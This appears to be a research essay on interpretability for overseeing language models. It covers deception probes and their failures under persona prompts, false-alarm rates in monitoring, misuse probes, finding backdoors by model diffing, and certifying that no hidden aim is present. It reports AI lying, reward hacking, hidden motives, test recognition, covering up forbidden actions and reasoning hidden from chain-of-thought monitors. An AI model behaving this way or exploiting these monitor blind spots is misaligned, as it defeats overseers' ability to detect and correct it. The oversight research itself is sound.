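A concept without its own latent may still be readable. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the less convenient possibility that a concept such as deception shows only in the weak activations of several other latents. The enormous dictionary is necessary only for rare concepts that nobody has named, since someone can write examples of any other concept and train a probe on them.

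Public dictionaries released since then have mostly been smaller. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, hosts one with 262,000 latents for Gemma 3 27B. It belongs to Gemma Scope 2, a collection that also includes transcoders, the dictionaries that stand in for MLP blocks. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders with 262,000 latents for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Two-thirds of the way through each model, between 165,000 and 194,000 latents were live, with no clear trend across model sizes. But some latents closely matched a single neuron, so they mostly repeated what the neurons already provided. Their share rose from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, apparently because the larger models have more neurons but their dictionaries are the same size.

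Better training can reduce the number of dead latents, though a live latent doesn't necessarily represent a concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on Gemma 3 4B with a million latents, 64 of them active per token. One training procedure kept about 895,000 latents alive, and another kept only 111,000.

### How many concepts could fit

A wide stream has room for far more than a billion directions. Suppose we choose N directions at random in d dimensions, giving each entry the value 1/√d or −1/√d. For any two of them, the chance that their cosine is larger than ε, in either direction, is at most 2 × exp(−ε²d/2). There are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap this much is at most N² × exp(−ε²d/2). That is less than 1 if

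N < exp(ε²d/4)

so at least one set of N directions must have no such pair. With an overlap of at most 0.2, the formula guarantees about 600 directions in the 640-number stream of Gemma 3 270M and about 2 × 10^23 in the 5,376-number stream of Gemma 3 27B. These are minimums. In 640 dimensions, for instance, 640 directions fit at exact right angles.

The tighter limit is on how many concepts can be active at once. If their interference has random signs, k other active concepts disturb a reading by about √(k/d). A hundred other active concepts would disturb it by about 40% in the smaller stream and 14% in the larger. This could be one reason why probes often work better on larger models, unless those models also have many more concepts active at once.

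A network needs many more neurons to compute concepts than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that must compute many new concepts from a few active ones, for example by checking many different pairs of concepts to see whether both are present. Both the inputs and the results are in superposition. They prove that computing m results takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m weights, and they construct a network that comes close to this minimum. Storing m concepts can take as few as log m neurons. So n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n concepts, even though they could store exponentially many.

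The lower bound comes from counting. Suppose a network must be able to put m concepts into any order, depending on its weights. There are m! orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million concepts, that is about 18.5 million bits, or 1.2 million weights of 16 bits each. A square matrix with that many weights connects about 1,100 neurons to another 1,100. For a billion concepts, the matrix must connect about 42,000 neurons to another 42,000. Multiplying the number of concepts by a thousand therefore multiplies the minimum number of neurons by about 39 and the minimum number of weights by about 1,500.

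The number of concepts a model can compute could therefore grow almost in proportion to its weights. If real models came close to this limit, the number of latents in a complete dictionary would have to grow at nearly the same rate. The dictionary would then grow faster than the model, because its weight count is the number of latents times the width of the stream. Nobody knows how close real models come to the limit, but they may fall far short of it if Linsefors is right that MLP neurons use little superposition.

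### The curve nobody has measured

We would most like to know how many units one concept takes in models of every size, with the labels, required accuracy and causal test held fixed. Nobody seems to have published such counts up to the largest models. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed models only up to 8 billion weights. The study of hallucination neurons went up to 70 billion, but its counts aren't comparable between models.

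Several studies follow one concept over a wide range of model sizes but measure accuracy instead of the number of units. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion weights. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) used probes to study whether 15 models with up to 70 billion weights could tell tests from real use, and found a power law relating this ability to model size. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* covers 12 models with up to 176 billion weights and reports a gain in AUC of about 5% for each tenfold increase in size.

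These results suggest that such concepts become easier to read in larger models, but they don't suggest that the concepts become more concentrated. A dense probe uses the whole stream in every model, and the larger models have wider streams. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* comes closer to measuring how much must be read by testing whether deception takes up one direction or several in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights.

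The concept being measured may also change with model size. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to lie instead of prompting them, the typical accuracy of the two probes fell from above 0.8 to 0.52 for one and 0.65 for the other, so the rising curve for prompted lies may partly measure something other than lying. A concept can split as models grow, as text in capitals did in Pythia. Grammatical number would be a better concept to test, because its labels are clear and even small models handle it well.

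The choice of models would matter too. Pythia models differ in both depth and width. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) varies the two separately and finds that width has more influence on how a model organises information about pairs and triples of tokens. Developers don't publish the activations of the largest closed models, but the lie-detection study shows that outside researchers can already fit probes to open models with a trillion weights.

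## What the cost means for overseeing a model

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions that people would like to ask about a model they oversee. For example, is the model reward hacking on a given input, meaning that it gets a high score without doing the task as intended? Does it treat users differently once it infers something about who they are, and if so, along what axis? Does it have an objective that it wouldn't admit to?

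Answering these questions takes different kinds of work. Reward hacking is already a named concept, so an overseer can train a probe and watch for it. For the question about users, the overseer doesn't know in advance which concept to look for and has to search for one that nobody has named. Answering "no" to the question about objectives requires certifying that a concept is absent.

Watching for a concept requires a reading at every token, but each reading takes so little compute with a probe that most of the work is obtaining labels and following up alarms. When searching for a concept, finding it is the largest part of the work. Certifying that a concept is absent consists almost entirely of checking, and nobody knows how to complete that checking.

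### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built several probes for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one on true scientific facts that the model stated after being told to be either honest or dishonest. They trained another on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. A third, which needed almost no data, is the difference between the model's activations for "Yes" and "No" in reply to "Are you being deceptive?"

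Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, retested these three probes and five others on Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model personas that reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and asked it questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. For comparison, they asked the same questions with a prompt saying only that the model is a helpful assistant. Across three models and 15 personas, this gave 8,916 replies to about 1,500 questions.

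A probe could do well on these replies without detecting falsehood, because every false reply follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. In a second test, the researchers therefore put both the true and the false reply after the persona prompt. In a third, they separated truth from obedience. They asked the model "What is 7+6?" and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

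The table gives the AUC for six of the probes, counting a probe as correct when it ranks the true reply as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
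| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, some after an order to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" ranked replies mostly backwards in the first test and mostly correctly in the others, so reversing its sign wouldn't fix it. The probe with by far the most training data did well with the persona prompt, but in the last test it ranked the wrong answer as more truthful 97% of the time. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped, because dishonest replies in ordinary training data also tend to be disobedient.

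Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row themselves. To separate obedience from truth, they added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The probe's perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did best with the persona prompts, which were not in its training data.

A monitor in use would see only replies that the model wrote in the context at hand, so the test with separate prompts is in one way the most realistic. But a probe that scores well on it may still fail when the prompts change. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Kretschmar and colleagues (2026), who found that the Goldowsky-Dill probes failed to generalise, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's representation of truth can drift very far during a conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues also expect their own probe to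 have confounders they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their tests for known confounders, but its AUC with the persona prompts was 0.17.

### Why deception is hard to label

A person can label a text as French by reading it. Labelling a reply as deceptive also requires knowing what the model believes, because a common definition of deception is stating something the speaker believes to be false. Without that knowledge, a labeller may mistake an honest error for a lie.

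Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the plain assistant prompt and kept it only if the model's answers were correct. They counted a later reply that contradicted those answers as a lie. This method works for questions with short, settled answers, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun. It is much harder to apply to a claim like "I tried every approach I could think of", which has no reference answer.

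The method also depends on a definition of lying that others might not share. When a model is asked to play a flat-earther and says false things, many people would call this acting. The researchers count it as lying because a user sees the same false content either way. If it counted as acting instead, a probe that followed the persona's beliefs would be working correctly.

Training a model to lie can avoid the problem, because the labels then come from the training. But Cooney and colleagues found that probes that detect prompted lies well can do much worse on lies a model was trained to tell. A deception probe therefore takes almost no effort to read and little to fit, and most of the work goes into producing examples that would show it detects deception rather than disobedience or acting.

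Some related concepts are easier to recover. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. An overseer can often tell from an agent's actions that it cheated on a test, without determining what it believed.

### A hundred deceptive replies in a million

Even a probe with good labels can raise mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose a probe detects 95% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. In a million replies, 100 of them deceptive, it catches 95 and wrongly flags 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one in 100 of those 10,094 alarms is real, and a person spending five minutes on each would need about 840 hours to review them all.

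Detecting all 100 would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. We can't tell from a test set of 1,000 honest replies whether a probe achieves that, because it would probably raise no false alarms on the set whether its rate was one in 10,500 or one in 5,000.

A probe with a nearly perfect AUC can still miss most deceptive replies when few false alarms are allowed. If its readings for honest and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 means it detects about 72% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate, but only about 21% at one false alarm per 10,000 honest replies. At that lower rate, among a million honest replies and 100 deceptive ones, it would flag about 100 honest replies and 21 deceptive ones.

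### What deployed probes cost to run

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on this work when it deployed such probes in Gemini. Having a separate language model read every request instead could double the cost of serving each request if the monitor is as capable as the model it monitors. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, and the researchers put its cost at less than one ten-thousandth of a monitoring model's. They cite 2025 and 2026 studies by Anthropic researchers that also found probes to be a promising and cheap way to detect misuse.

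The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with Flash's 0.3%, and 6.7% of harmless questions about security, compared with Flash's 14.1%. Both missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. Flash had a lower overall error rate (2.04% against 2.64%) on the researchers' weighted average, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. They weighted it this way because attacks are so rare that even a small false alarm rate would affect far more harmless users than attackers.

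Combining the probe with Flash gave the best results. The probe alone classifies prompts when its reading is very low or very high, and the rest go to Flash. One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars for most settings overlap.

The same arrangement would help in the deception example. If a monitoring model uses one unit of compute per reply, running it on every reply takes a million units. Running the probe on every reply takes at most 100 units, and having the monitoring model check the 10,094 replies it flags takes another 10,094. The total is about 1% of the compute needed to run the monitoring model on everything, and 99% of that total goes on checking flagged replies. Halving the probe's false alarms would therefore save nearly half the total, while reducing the compute the probe itself uses would save almost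 nothing.

The monitoring model would also reduce the number of alarms that reach a person. If it confirmed 5% of the false alarms and 90% of the real ones, about 500 false alarms and 86 real ones would remain, so about one in seven would be real. This assumes the probe and the monitoring model make unrelated mistakes. If both tended to mistake disobedience for deception, the monitoring model would confirm many more of the probe's false alarms.

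Longer prompts make the false alarm problem worse. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe averages its reading over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. The longest harmless prompts in their tests had around 900,000 tokens. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 59% of such prompts would set one off. One design they tried flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, but the selected probe flagged only 1.2%. Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

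Work by AI agents raises a similar difficulty, because an agent may take many steps on one task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests probes on 6,282 records of agents at work, divided into about 117,000 labelled chunks, or roughly 19 per record. A record counts as harmful if any of its chunks is. If each harmless chunk had a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, 17% of harmless records of that length would trigger at least one alarm. The researchers set separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's actions in response, because a cut-off that suits one may not suit the other.

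Testing a monitor for cyber misuse on realistic work took more than 100,000 labelled chunks, in addition to the training data, even though cyber misuse is a much clearer concept than deception and experts can judge it from the text alone. Kramár and colleagues warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt, so they regard probes as one safeguard to use alongside others.

### Detectors without labels

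An overseer who has a name for a concept but no labelled examples may be able to recover it from the model's neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for a concept using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The evidence for each neuron was the passages that activate it most, existing automated descriptions of it, and the words that its output promotes according to the J-lens.

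These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are a reasonable choice when labels are scarce. People can also use them to find passages to label, then train a probe on those labels.

Shone and Dunlap presumably looked at outputs because automated descriptions can miss them, as with the "John" neuron. Their detectors still start from a concept that somebody thought of, so they reduce the work of finding it but don't address concepts that have no name.

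### Searching for what nobody has named

Shone and Dunlap came closer to an open search when they compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Researchers had deliberately given these models bad behaviours. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

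Comparing each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights, without having to guess the trigger first. Neurons are easy to match because fine-tuning leaves each one in the same position in the network. In this comparison, fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so what is known about a neuron in the original model remains a useful guide after fine-tuning.

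Comparing a model with its original version greatly reduces the work of searching, since an auditor can start with the neurons that changed most instead of all 458,752 in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. But the original must be trustworthy. If a model acquired a behaviour during its main training, both versions would have it and the comparison would show no difference.

Tools that produce words can search a single model. Natural language autoencoders, for example, identified Russian in Claude Opus 4.6 before the model had written any. The remaining work is checking what the tools find. The prompt mentioned vodka, which alone could have explained the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian.

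Other findings can't be checked against a known answer. The researchers can't confirm that a model suspected it was being tested, because nobody can observe what it believes. Instead, they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The tool's descriptions then mentioned testing less often, as they should if the model was less suspicious. This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something relevant, but the experiment was designed for one concept, and the next unnamed concept would need its own.

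Steinhardt proposes doing more of this work in advance by training an AI system on a large collection of experiments about one model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers, until the system can answer questions about that model in ordinary language. The system should turn a vague question into a testable criterion and produce data that meet it. In the terms used for the J-lens, this would put more work into building the tool so that each concept takes less work to check. As of July 2026, this was still a research plan, and Steinhardt expected many details to change.

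### Certifying that a concept is absent

An accurate probe for deception gives some evidence of deception when it fires, but the model may still be deceiving when the probe doesn't fire. The model may carry the information in a place the probe doesn't read, or deceive in a way the labels didn't cover.

Anyone certifying that a model lacks a concept has to rule out every copy of it. Copies are common, as with French and gender, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

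Unlearning means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. The models scored lower on questions about cyberattacks after this training. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone who relied on the test scores could wrongly certify that the knowledge was gone.

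A form of a concept that people didn't label is harder to rule out, because no test on the labelled examples can reveal it. Suppose all the labelled examples of deception are false statements, and a probe detects 95% of them. If deception in real use is half false statements and half misleading omissions, and the probe detects only 20% of the omissions, it misses 42.5% of all deception, even though its measured miss rate is 5%.

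How much an unsuccessful search should reassure us depends on how often it would have succeeded. Let p be the chance, before searching, that the model has a hidden aim, and q the chance that the search would find it if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance becomes

p × (1 − q) / (p × (1 − q) + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive, and a search would find that motive 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6%. The auditor with a natural language autoencoder found Claude Haiku 3.5's hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts. At a 15% success rate, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6%. Repeating the audit helps less than independent searches would, because the same tool is likely to miss the same things. We also know how often a search works only for motives that researchers planted.

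Watching a model's behaviour can also miss rare problems. If none of n independent replies shows a behaviour, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at that confidence takes about three million replies, a detector that catches every instance, and a sample that resembles the situations we care about.

Companies that have to make such a claim therefore combine several arguments. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of the finished models. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support a stronger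 conclusion, provided they don't all fail for the same reason.

For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. The limitations it lists include that some forms of such misalignment may be harder to find than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. More frequent recognition would weaken the assessment of the finished models, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

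### Monitoring now or reading everything

Researchers disagree about which of these jobs interpretability should serve. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring misalignment that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

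Current models already misbehave in ways that need explaining. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted, and they can't wait for a complete account of the network.

Models are also writing out less of their reasoning. Many models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, and overseers have relied on reading it. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a chain of thought takes another model a lot of computation, but finding the concepts in it takes almost none, because they are already in words. As reasoning moves into the activations,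 overseers have to search there for concepts they used to find in the text.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with experiments to measure progress. According to a course outline by MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several defences. On this view, a probe that misses some deception is still worth running, but it isn't realistic to try to certify that a model is free of deception by reading its activations.

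Cammarata is much more hopeful about reading a whole network. If most neurons have one main job, researchers can study the network directly instead of first untangling it with a second model, and AI agents can run large numbers of the experiments. Tigges and colleagues add that short descriptions best predict the activations a model depends on most.

Describing every neuron in a model may be feasible. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.33 million neurons, each with two poles, for a total of 2.67 million poles. If an agent needed ten minutes to investigate and describe each pole, the whole model would take about 444,000 hours, which 10,000 agents could complete in under two days. The same descriptions would then serve for any number of concepts.

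Such a catalogue would reduce the work of watching and searching, but it would be incomplete. If 2–4% of poles remained unexplained, as in Cammarata's audits, Gemma 3 27B would have between 53,000 and 107,000 unexplained poles. The catalogue would also leave out attention and the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 such connections to account for the choice of a verb. Someone watching for cyber misuse can ignore nearly everything that is missing, but someone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden aim can't, because the aim might depend on any of it.

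The two camps disagree more about what to do first than about what neurons mean. Lindsey doesn't argue that reading a network completely is impossible, and Cammarata presents the case for doing so as a working hypothesis. Anthropic's own fellowship programme produced some of the best evidence for readable neurons less than two weeks before Lindsey's announcement.
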